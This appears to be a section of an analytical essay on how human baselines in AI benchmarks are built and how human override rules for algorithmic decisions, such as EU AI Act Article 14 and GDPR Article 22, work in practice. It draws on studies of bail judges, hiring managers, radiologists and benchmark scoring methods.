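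The five best models still beat this flattering baseline, scoring 96% to 98% on a single try. Kelly and colleagues place more weight on reliability. They wrote four versions of each question and asked how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, which the researchers consider a serious shortfall.

People did not take the same sixteen-answer test as the models. If a person has a 90.8% chance of answering each version correctly and her mistakes are unrelated, she will get all four right, once each, only about 68% of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got all sixteen answers right 92.4% of the time. Near-perfect consistency is a reasonable requirement for software that may do the same job a million times, but it does not describe how people perform.

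The mix of subjects also affects the comparison. On the exam's original 315 questions, people scored lowest on mathematics (76%) and reasoning (77%) and highest on pictures (84%), while models scored highest on mathematics and lowest on pictures. A researcher could therefore make either side look better by adding more questions in its strongest subjects, even if every question were fair.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Kelly and colleagues count a model's refusal to answer as a failure, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn left out the one task that Opus 5.5 refused. This could have inflated the model's advantage, but when they scored everyone on the remaining seven tasks, that advantage fell only from 2.30 to 2.25.

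### How the answers become one score

A majority vote can be much more accurate than the people who cast it. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. The individuals in WiC scored 80% on average, 2.3 points above the best system. A majority vote of five might have beaten it by 16 points. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to be confused by the same sentences. Voting lowers the score on questions that mislead most people. If each of the five has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time.

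A majority vote overstates human performance if the machine would replace one person, but it is the right comparison if the machine would replace a committee. The choice changes the result in *TasteBench* (2026), where people and models try to rank foods in the same order as the average of a tasting panel. The median of 627 tasters ordered 65.0% of pairs correctly, and the best model ordered 66.1% of the same pairs correctly. On a wider set of pairs, though, the model only matched the pooled ratings of about two tasters, and the likely ceiling on accuracy was 82.5%, so a good-sized panel would outperform it.

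The first version of SQuAD had the opposite fault. Its creators marked one person's answer to each question against other people's answers, so someone who understood the passage could lose the point by highlighting a slightly longer phrase than the others did. Declerck and colleagues think this probably made the human score too low.

Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each problem, out of an average of three. If three equally good experts differ only by luck, the best of their scores will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above their true level. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six attempts by each model, which doesn't raise the models' scores in this way. The comparison therefore favors the humans, which makes Opus 5.5's lead more convincing and means that its advantage over a typical expert is probably greater than 2.3.

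The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-3 is also a composite, because only two of the ten people who tried each game had to beat it. A game that only one person in ten can beat had about a 26% chance of meeting that requirement. Many of the games were easier, and six or more people finished each of them.

### Who writes the answer key

People write most answer keys, and some of their answers are wrong. One SuperGLUE question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer in the key is yes, so a careful reader loses a point. A system trained on thousands of similar questions may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the key, and so get the point for a wrong answer. Errors of this kind make AI systems look better relative to people than they are.

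When only the AI takes a test, errors in the answer key make humans look better by comparison. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close check of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. In 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score 84%, and anyone who assumed that a good physicist would get 100% would blame the model for the difference. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded answers to leading physics tests also found that some evaluations were faulty and that models scored close to the maximum.

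*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from physicists, who also supplied the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. An automated check after the final runs found two questions that left some conventions open, so more than one answer could be right. Chandra and colleagues therefore accept answers based on any of the conventions the models used.

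No group of physicists took this test, and it is hard to see how one could, because physics is too specialised for anyone to attempt more than a fraction of the problems. AI is therefore compared with a team of specialists, each working on a problem they chose, often with code from an earlier paper. Each specialist scores 100% by definition, because their solution is treated as correct unless somebody finds a mistake. The team isn't entirely human, since some contributors used AI to help solve their problems.

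Correcting an answer key can introduce bias. If researchers recheck only the questions where a model disagrees with the key, the model's score can rise but never fall, because they miss the questions where the model and the key have the same wrong answer. Shared mistakes are probably rare when answers are as hard to guess as these, but researchers could find out how rare by also checking a few questions where the two agree.

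### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a research organisation in California, uses people's time instead of their scores. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt software tasks while METR times them.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. (To get the geometric mean of four numbers, multiply them together and take the fourth root.)
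3. AI models attempt each task about eight times.
4. A curve fitted to the results shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula for the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

where t is the length of the task, β is how steeply the chance falls, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. So a model with a horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours. For OpenAI's o3, in 2025, the horizon was about 110 minutes.

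The second step leaves out everybody who failed. Suppose four engineers attempt a task. One finishes in 1 hour and another in 4, while the other two give up, though each would have finished in 8 hours. METR's method gives the task a length of

√(1 × 4) = 2 hours

If all four had finished, it would have been

⁴√(1 × 4 × 8 × 8) = 4 hours

A model that can do this task gets credit for two hours of human work instead of four, which makes humans look faster than they are. Paying people extra for speed would shorten the recorded times further. It might also lead people to abandon tasks that were going badly, and their times would then be excluded too.

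This problem matters because people failed often. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded. Kwa and colleagues also looked at 32 failures by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model had given up too early in 16 of them. Those failures counted against the model, but the human average excluded people who gave up. If METR scored people as it scores models, they too would have a finite time horizon.

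METR's use of professionals who know their field but are new to the particular task makes AI systems look more capable. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A company that gives its own engineers' work to an AI should therefore expect the AI to manage shorter jobs than its time horizon suggests.

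Some of these errors matter less for the trend. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon is twice as long too, but the horizon still doubles at the same rate, about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The rate would be wrong if the error grew with task length. People probably give up more often on long tasks, so leaving out failed attempts would shorten the estimates for those tasks the most and make AI progress look slower than it is.

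METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that this holds fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

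They also tested their curves on tasks left out of the fitting, and the curves predicted the models' results better than a version of METR's own curve did on all 12 measures they used. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they cite another 2026 study, by Mertens and colleagues, in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time may therefore be a useful measure for software but not for much other work.

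### Where self-enhancement could enter

None of the steps so far depends on self-enhancement bias. Low pay and small samples distort a baseline even if the researchers don't overrate themselves. In a few places, though, a researcher's opinion of human ability, or of her own, can replace a measurement.

In 2025, 21 of METR's 169 tasks had no human timing, so Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates of how long they would take. In the larger set that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 29% of tasks had no human timing, partly because too few people had succeeded at some of them. An expert who overrates her own speed will guess too short a time, which makes AI look less capable. But she might also guess too long a time if she thinks most engineers are much slower than she is. METR could check whether the estimates run short or long by asking experts to estimate tasks it has already timed.

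Test writers also have to judge what people find easy. Kelly and colleagues judged that all 315 of their questions could be solved easily without special knowledge, but on a fifth of them, fewer than three in four people answered correctly. This is some evidence that test writers overrate people, but it concerns people in general rather than the writers themselves, so it looks more like anthropofabulation than self-enhancement. The writers also knew the answers, which can make any question seem easier.

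A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to human error and the other 4 to a faulty question or answer key. On one question, three of the four testers made mistakes when listing the capital letters in a sentence, though they surely knew what a capital letter was. The question writers may have been right about what people can do but wrong about how reliably they do it, which is Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. To their credit, the writers had people test the questions. Otherwise, those questions would have stayed in the exam as things that everybody can do.

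A test's authors can also serve as its human baseline, as the physicists in TheoPhysEval did. One of them took about a day to adapt his own earlier calculation, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days. They may well be right, but they are specialists comparing themselves with their colleagues on problems they chose themselves, which is where one would expect overplacement, if it occurs at all. The estimate doesn't affect the model's score, but it does affect any claim about how much human work the model saves.

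Researchers can also raise the standard after a machine has met it. When systems overtook people on GLUE, researchers had already begun to replace it with a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) offers a better explanation for this than hurt pride. A question helps to distinguish between models only if its difficulty is close to their ability, so once they all get it right, it no longer shows which of them is better.

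That is a good reason to ask harder questions, but not to raise the human standard. Suppose a hospital says it will use a program once it matches the average radiologist. If the program does, and the hospital then requires it to match the best radiologist in the country, the hospital has raised H without learning anything new about the program. It may have good reasons, but the need to distinguish between models isn't one of them. ARC Prize lowered H when it replaced the second-best player with the median one.

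The papers described here didn't measure what test makers thought of their own ability, so they can't show that self-enhancement has distorted any baseline. A fairly cheap experiment could test for this. Researchers could first ask people who write a test to predict their own scores and the public's scores on questions written by a colleague. Both groups would then answer those questions. Comparing the predictions with the actual scores would show whether the writers overrate themselves, people in general, or both. The researchers could also ask the writers which human an AI should match, to see whether those who rate themselves highest choose the most demanding standard.

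### Reporting rules, and testing people together with AI

Good reporting lets others notice a bad baseline, though it can't repair one. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting how AI developers test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were and how it recruited them, give their scores, explain how it got them to perform, and list any differences between their test and the AI's. A developer without a baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison.

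Under these rules, a report on BoolQ would have had to state that people were tested on 100 questions and the systems on all of them. But the standard covers only reporting, so a developer could comply with it and still test only three unmotivated students. Declerck and colleagues also want researchers to publish each person's individual answers. Anyone could then calculate a majority vote or the best person's score, instead of the average, and check whether the system still scores higher.

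Setting a high human baseline is usually cautious, but it is reckless when the ability being tested is dangerous. The insurance clerk who overrated people would turn down a useful program, but a developer who overrates the average virologist may release a model in the belief that it is still well below expert level, when it has already caught up.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to testing people and machines against each other. Many people will use AI as a partner, and separate scores don't show how well the two will do together. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate could make the team worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. In another study they cite, people and AI together assessed medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. The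 same applies to misuse, since the purpose of a weapons test is to find out what a malicious person could do with the model's help.

They would keep tests of AI alone as a quick first check, and they agree that a self-driving car needs one. The next steps would be trials with simulated users and then, before release, with real people. Their case is partly economic, because they hope such tests will encourage companies to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Readers who doubt that effect can still accept that a product people will use needs testing with people.

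Recruiting people is slower and more expensive than running a program, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing testing platforms and saving full trials for systems that are close to release. The results of testing human-AI teams also depend on which people are chosen. In a study of creative work by Chen and Chan, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, AI feedback brought non-experts closer to the standard of experts, but experts did worse when the AI wrote the main draft for them. A developer could make the same product look helpful or harmful by choosing whom to test it on.

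Simulated users would save money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the simulations probably show too little of people's fatigue and bias. This is a serious gap in a study of how self-enhancement affects the use of AI. A simulated clerk with an accurate view of her own ability would accept the program's better answers, and the developer would learn only after release that real clerks reject them.

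## Human override rules and what people do with them

For some uses of AI, the law gives a person the final decision. But economists have studied judges and managers who could overrule an algorithm, and found that overruling it often made the results worse.

### What the rules require

The broadest rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, ignore or reverse any output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When software identifies a face in a crowd, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have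 separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards.

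By contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016). It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene, so the override comes after the decision and at the request of the person affected.

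The European Commission wants to make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels and opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft of the member states' position left the change out. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the states agreed on their position in October 2026 and now have to negotiate a final text, so Article 22 still stands.

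Britain has already loosened its version. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 2026, lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them object, reach a human and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards.

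The British rules treat a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define what that means. The test for the intelligence services is weaker. A decision of theirs falls outside the rules on automation if a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody used it.

Article 14 requires the most of people, because the overseer has to find the errors herself and then do something that reduces the harm. Under the GDPR and the British Act, the person affected can point to the suspected error, and the reviewer only has to recognise it.

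Article 14 names only one mistake overseers can make, which is trusting the machine too much. Self-enhancement would lead them to trust themselves too much. The article doesn't mention that mistake, although one could argue that the duty to help overseers understand a system's "capacities" covers it.

Even the warning about automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. An official with two hundred files to clear by Friday may know about automation bias and still approve everything. Another article of the Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't require anyone to measure how good their overrides are. The 2026 amendments also replaced a general duty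 to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

### When an override helps

An override makes decisions more accurate only if the person is right more often than the AI on the cases she changes. Suppose a system would decide A out of 100 cases correctly by itself, and a person changes n of them. If she is right on a fraction p of those n cases, and the system would have been right on a fraction a of them, the number of correct decisions becomes

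A + n × (p − a)

If there are only two possible answers, such as paying or refusing a claim, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. Then a = 1 − p, and she has to be right in more than half of those cases.

The insurance clerk from earlier examples judges 70 claims in 100 correctly, and the program judges 76 correctly. If she changes ten of its decisions and is right about seven of them, the total rises to

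76 + 10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 80

She is worse than the program overall, but she knows where it tends to go wrong. If she picked ten claims at random instead, she would be right about only 24% of them, and the total would fall to about 71.

Overrating herself makes it harder for her to judge when to overrule the program. If her mistakes are unrelated to the program's, they will disagree on about 40 claims in 100, and she will be right in 42% of those disagreements, so she should usually defer to the program. But she thinks she judges 80 claims correctly, and if she did, she would be right in 56% of their disagreements. Overrating herself by ten points is therefore enough to make overruling the program every time they disagree seem worthwhile. If she did that, the number of correct judgments would fall to 70, which is what she scores on her own.

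The more accurate a system is, the fewer overrides can improve its results. If a program decides 95 of 100 claims correctly, a clerk who changes ten decisions can at best correct the five mistakes and spoil five correct decisions, which leaves the total at 95. If she changes twenty, the total falls even if she corrects all five mistakes.

This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a needless extra scan, a radiologist who overrules a program and orders the scan does more good than harm if she is right more than one time in eleven. An overseer can therefore lower a system's accuracy and still be useful, if her overrides guard against the worse mistake.

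### Ninety per cent of judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides in 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm added up points for things like age and criminal record, then recommended releasing or detaining each defendant until trial. Judges could overrule it for any reason, but their one legal objective was to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

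| Algorithm's recommendation | Share of cases | How often judges overrule it | Overrides per judge (rough average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% | 60 |
| Detain | 16% | More than half | 50 |

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues got around this in three steps:

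1. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers looked at how misconduct rose as judges released more people with a given range of scores, and extended that line to estimate what would happen if judges released all of them.
2. They used these estimates to work out how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did, starting with the lowest scores.
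3. They compared that figure with the judge's actual results.

Matching the release rates matters because otherwise a lenient judge would look unskilled simply for releasing more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them misbehave. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have misbehaved, her choice of whom to release led to two extra cases of misconduct. Her leniency can't explain the difference, because both groups have 80 people.

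On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The right to overrule the algorithm was valuable only for the 10% of judges who beat it, about six out of 62.

These judges were no more experienced than the others, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey about when they set money bail, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to things that predict little, such as an address in another state, and detained more low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

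The exact shares depend on the first step. Without the random assignment, and with only best-case or worst-case assumptions about everyone the judges detained, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues tried several other ways of extending the line and got similar results, which makes the finding fairly convincing. The finding may not carry over to judges who know more about defendants, because judges in this court usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearings lasted less than five minutes.

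If the judges had known how skilled they were, the best would have overruled the algorithm often and the rest would mostly have followed it. Instead, both groups overruled it at similar rates. One would expect this if most judges overrated their judgement, but Angelova and colleagues don't report asking them to rate their own skill. A judge with a modest view of her skill might also have made bad overrides, because a defendant she wrongly detained couldn't prove her wrong and so she had little chance to learn from her mistakes.

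### Managers and radiologists

Evidence from hiring supports the same conclusion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. An early draft of the paper reports that the test was introduced in stages across 131 locations and increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15%.

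The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions had workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, those who made more of them should have had better workers. Workers who leave sooner may still do the job better, but Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers were trading longer stays for some other quality and concluded that this was unlikely.

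Hoffman, one of the researchers, did blame self-enhancement. He told a reporter that people are usually overconfident about what they can learn (*Who's better at making hiring decisions, job tests or managers*, 2015). That is a reasonable guess from someone who knows the data, but the study measured whom managers hired, not what they thought of themselves. A manager who hires her neighbour's son over an applicant rated green may know that he is the weaker candidate.

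People can misuse a prediction without overruling it outright, as a study of radiologists shows. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists cases with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's history. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the patient's history.

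Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image. If a shadow on an X-ray misleads both the radiologist and the program, their agreement is much weaker evidence than two independent opinions, but the radiologist still becomes more confident. Giving the prediction too little weight could be self-enhancement, but the double counting is a mistake about probability that even a very humble radiologist could make.

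A meta-analysis suggests that such problems are common. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

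That last pattern is awkward for override rules because it suggests that people use an AI well when they are good enough to spot its mistakes, and that their corrections increasingly do harm as systems overtake them. But results vary widely around the average, and many of the experiments used ordinary participants who were new to the system. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the predictor outperformed most judges, and the best judges still improved on it.

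Recent experiments haven't overturned these findings. In Loconte and colleagues' 2025 lie-detection experiment, people who saw an accurate AI's scores did worse than the AI alone, but in the 2026 skin-diagnosis study that Zewe describes, clinicians were more likely than other people to catch the AI's mistakes. Neither study observed professionals overriding one of today's leading models at work, so the best field evidence still concerns simple scoring tools. Overrides have less room to help when the system is stronger. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 physics problems right in TheoPhysEval, so a supervisor who changed two of its answers could at best have matched its score.

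### Can people tell when a machine is about to fail?

An overseer who is meant to step in before an accident has to see it coming. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested this with 119 students in Zurich and a video game about landing a spaceship on the moon. The students played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched the first half to three quarters of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human, and predicted whether each would succeed, with money for correct guesses. The researchers chose the recordings so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often. These are the shares of correct predictions among students who knew which pilot they were watching:

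| Landing | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed | 54.2% | 65.9% |

The students predicted the AI's landings correctly 59% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always answered "success", since 60% of the landings succeeded. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap in how well students predicted the two pilots to the pilots' different styles. The human tried to steady the ship above the landing pad, while the AI tended to come down to one side and slide across. Students who didn't know which pilot was which predicted the AI's landings about equally badly, so the AI label didn't explain the poor predictions.

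The students didn't notice that the AI was harder to predict. On average, they guessed their score with the AI about correctly and slightly underestimated their score with the human, so they weren't generally overconfident. But those who had landed the ship more often themselves wrongly thought they were better at predicting. An organisation that picks its most skilled worker to supervise a machine may therefore get someone who is more confident but no better at spotting the machine's failures.

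The students only predicted whether the AI would crash. If they had taken over the controls whenever they expected a crash, they would have stepped in about 45 times in 100 landings, including 23 in which the AI would have landed safely. The students landed successfully in only 10.5% of their own practice rounds. If they had done no better after taking over, safe landings would have dropped from 60 to about 42.

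A button that safely abandons the landing would have prevented about 22 of the 40 crashes and wasted 23 attempts, which is a good trade if there are people on board. Article 14 requires both the power to reverse an output and a way to stop the system safely. Stopping the system is much easier for the human, because she only has to notice that something is wrong and doesn't have to do the job better herself.

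### Green's objection

If people are poor at correcting algorithms, a rule that relies on them to do so may be worse than no rule. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because they appear to offer protection that they don't provide.

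A hypothetical city wants software to detect benefit fraud. Critics show that it often accuses innocent people, and the city replies that a caseworker will check every accusation. The objection no longer carries weight, and the city buys the software. The caseworker gets three minutes per file and approves nearly every accusation. When a newspaper finds a family that has wrongly lost its income, the city blames the caseworker on the grounds that they could have rejected the accusation.

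A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking over it.

Whether an override rule helps depends on what would have happened without it. A hurried caseworker is still better than nobody if the city would have bought the software anyway and her few overrides are mostly right. But if the city approved the software because oversight was promised, the rule contributed to every false accusation. Green proposes requiring the agency to first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and present both to the public.

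The AI Act partly meets this objection, because human oversight is only one of its requirements and is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the others are met. A provider can't excuse bad data by pointing to human oversight. But the Act doesn't require evidence that a particular system's overseers catch its errors, which is the evidence Green most wants.

The bail study fits awkwardly with Green's argument because the algorithm predicted misconduct better than most of the judges supervising it, so they weren't legitimizing an inaccurate tool. Someone who shares Green's concerns could answer that even if a score is accurate, a city still has to justify locking people up for what it predicts they will do. A judge's signature can also make it easier for the city to avoid giving that justification.

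### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Some reasons for keeping a human in charge would hold even if every override made the decision slightly worse. Kandul and colleagues note that one purpose of human control is to have somebody to hold responsible when a system causes harm. Nobody can punish a point score, but a wronged defendant can appeal against a judge's decision and voters can remove the judge.

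Accountability also changes how people use an algorithm, sometimes for the worse. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks this may be because the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say she followed the official advice.

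Elections seem to have a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their old habits soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Some of what looks like trust in the algorithm, or in oneself, may therefore be concern about who will get the blame, and a judge who thinks highly of her own judgement may still follow the algorithm before an election.

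Contestability means that the person affected can challenge the decision. This is fairer, and it also makes good overrides easier, because people who know they have been treated wrongly have a reason to complain. Suppose the program decides 100 claims and gets 24 wrong. If 12 of those claimants appeal, along with 8 whose claims it judged correctly, the program was wrong in 60% of the appeals. Even reversing all 20 decisions would increase the number of correct ones by four. Without appeals, a clerk has to search all 100 files for the program's mistakes. Claimants who appeal bring many of those mistakes to the reviewer, along with facts the program never had. Appeals don't help people who are too ill or too busy to complain, and nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received.

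Another reason is dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, describes the article as protecting people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. On this view, someone about to lose her home is owed another person's attention, even if that person is no better at judging her case. The argument has force, but it depends on her getting that attention, and a caseworker who approves her eviction after ten seconds treats her as an object just as much as the machine did.

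The right to a human also differs from the clerk's control premium, which harms the claimants rather than the clerk. A claimant who asks for a human reviewer bears most of the risk of a worse decision herself, so her preference deserves more respect. Helbing reads Article 22 as going further, because it prohibits automated decisions whether or not the person objects. On this reading, someone who prefers the more accurate machine can give up the protection only by explicitly consenting.

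Finally, the world may change in ways that the AI's training didn't cover. This reason does concern accuracy, but a study of ordinary cases can't measure it, because the failures that matter most may be too rare to show up. The bail algorithm went out of use in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the interviews it relied on. People outside the system could see that its normal conditions no longer held and switch it off without having to predict any defendant's behavior better than it did. A judge's bad record on daily overrides is therefore a weak argument against giving someone the power to suspend the whole system.

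### Do override rules reflect a flattering view of people?

A lawmaker who insists on human oversight might overrate human judgement, or might want people to stay in charge regardless. The texts of the laws give only a little evidence about which is true.

Article 14 takes human error into account. It includes a warning that overseers may defer to the machine, and it requires two people to confirm a face match because one might get it wrong. When the European Commission explained the predecessor to the GDPR's rule in 1992, it similarly worried that officials would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and so abdicate their own responsibility.

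But the only human failing in these examples that involves the machine is believing it too readily. A lawmaker who overrates human reasoning could easily write such a rule, assuming that people judge well unless they trust the computer too much. The bail judges and hiring managers made the opposite mistake by departing from good advice. If lawmakers did overlook that danger because they overrate people in general, their mistake would be closer to anthropofabulation than to self-enhancement, since they won't be reviewing loan applications themselves.

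Human override rules have simpler explanations than self-enhancement bias. When the EU first wrote its rule on automated decisions in the 1990s, computers were bad at most of the decisions it covered, and trusting people more was correct. Lawmakers also tend to hear about scandals in which software harmed people and nobody intervened, while few voters write to complain when an official overrules a good algorithm.

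The British reform lets organisations automate most significant decisions in exchange for safeguards, which lawmakers would be unlikely to allow if they valued human control for its own sake. In the threshold model, they lowered k, the value placed on control, but kept the right to reach a human afterwards. The reform looks more like a compromise between convenience and the ability to contest decisions than an attachment to human judgement.

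None of the evidence described here measures what lawmakers believe about their own ability or anyone else's, so self-enhancement may influence override laws, but this has not been shown. Researchers could easily test it by asking legislators to estimate how many of the 62 bail judges improved on the algorithm, telling them that about six did, and then asking whether they would change the rule. Legislators who guessed fifty and then changed their minds would have been relying on an inflated view of people. If any kept the rule anyway, they would have other reasons for it, which researchers could ask about.

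### Designing a better override

An agency has options between letting people overrule an algorithm freely and not letting them overrule it at all. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* describes a range from no algorithm, to predictions alone, to predictions with a recommendation, to binding rules. If Albright is right that a recommendation shields judges from blame, showing them only the predicted risk would leave them better informed but still responsible for the choice.

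The agency could require a written reason for each override. The reasons may not be the true causes of the decisions, but a supervisor can still check which ones go with good results. In the bail court, a supervisor might have learned from these records that overrides based on untreated addiction were useful, while those based on an out-of-state address were not. But writing reasons takes effort, and if only overrides need them, a tired official will approve the machine's output to leave work sooner. Requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals as well would reduce the difference in effort between overriding and approving.

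Limits on the size of an adjustment worked well in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, but they don't suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant. An agency could instead limit how many decisions people may change, or allow changes only when the score is close to the cut-off. It could base the first limit on the system's error rate, since more than ten overrides per hundred decisions can't improve on a system that makes five mistakes per hundred. Either limit would block some good overrides, for example when a judge knows something important about a defendant whose score isn't close to the cut-off.

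The most direct approach is to measure whose overrides help and give those people more freedom. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will suit everyone, because a policy's effect depends on each person's skill. Strict rules would have improved most judges' decisions but made those of the best six worse. Experience didn't distinguish the two groups, so an agency would have to look at results rather than seniority.

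It takes about 100 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish someone who is right in 60% of her overrides from someone who is right in half of them. The average judge in the bail study made about 110 overrides in three and a half years, but more than half of those put people in jail, where nobody could see whether she had been right. That left about 50 she could learn from. A court could pool its judges' cases and use random assignment, as the researchers did, but this would measure judges as a group better than any one of them. An insurer can check decisions more easily by having a second clerk re-examine a random sample of claims without knowing who decided them or how.

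The insurer could also ask the clerk for her own decision before she sees the program's. It would then have a record of how often she is right when they disagree, which is the number she needs and is most likely to get wrong. She may still overrate herself after seeing the record, as the chess players did after seeing their ratings. But the insurer could act on it anyway, for instance by letting her overrule the program only on the kinds of claim where she has been right more often than it has.

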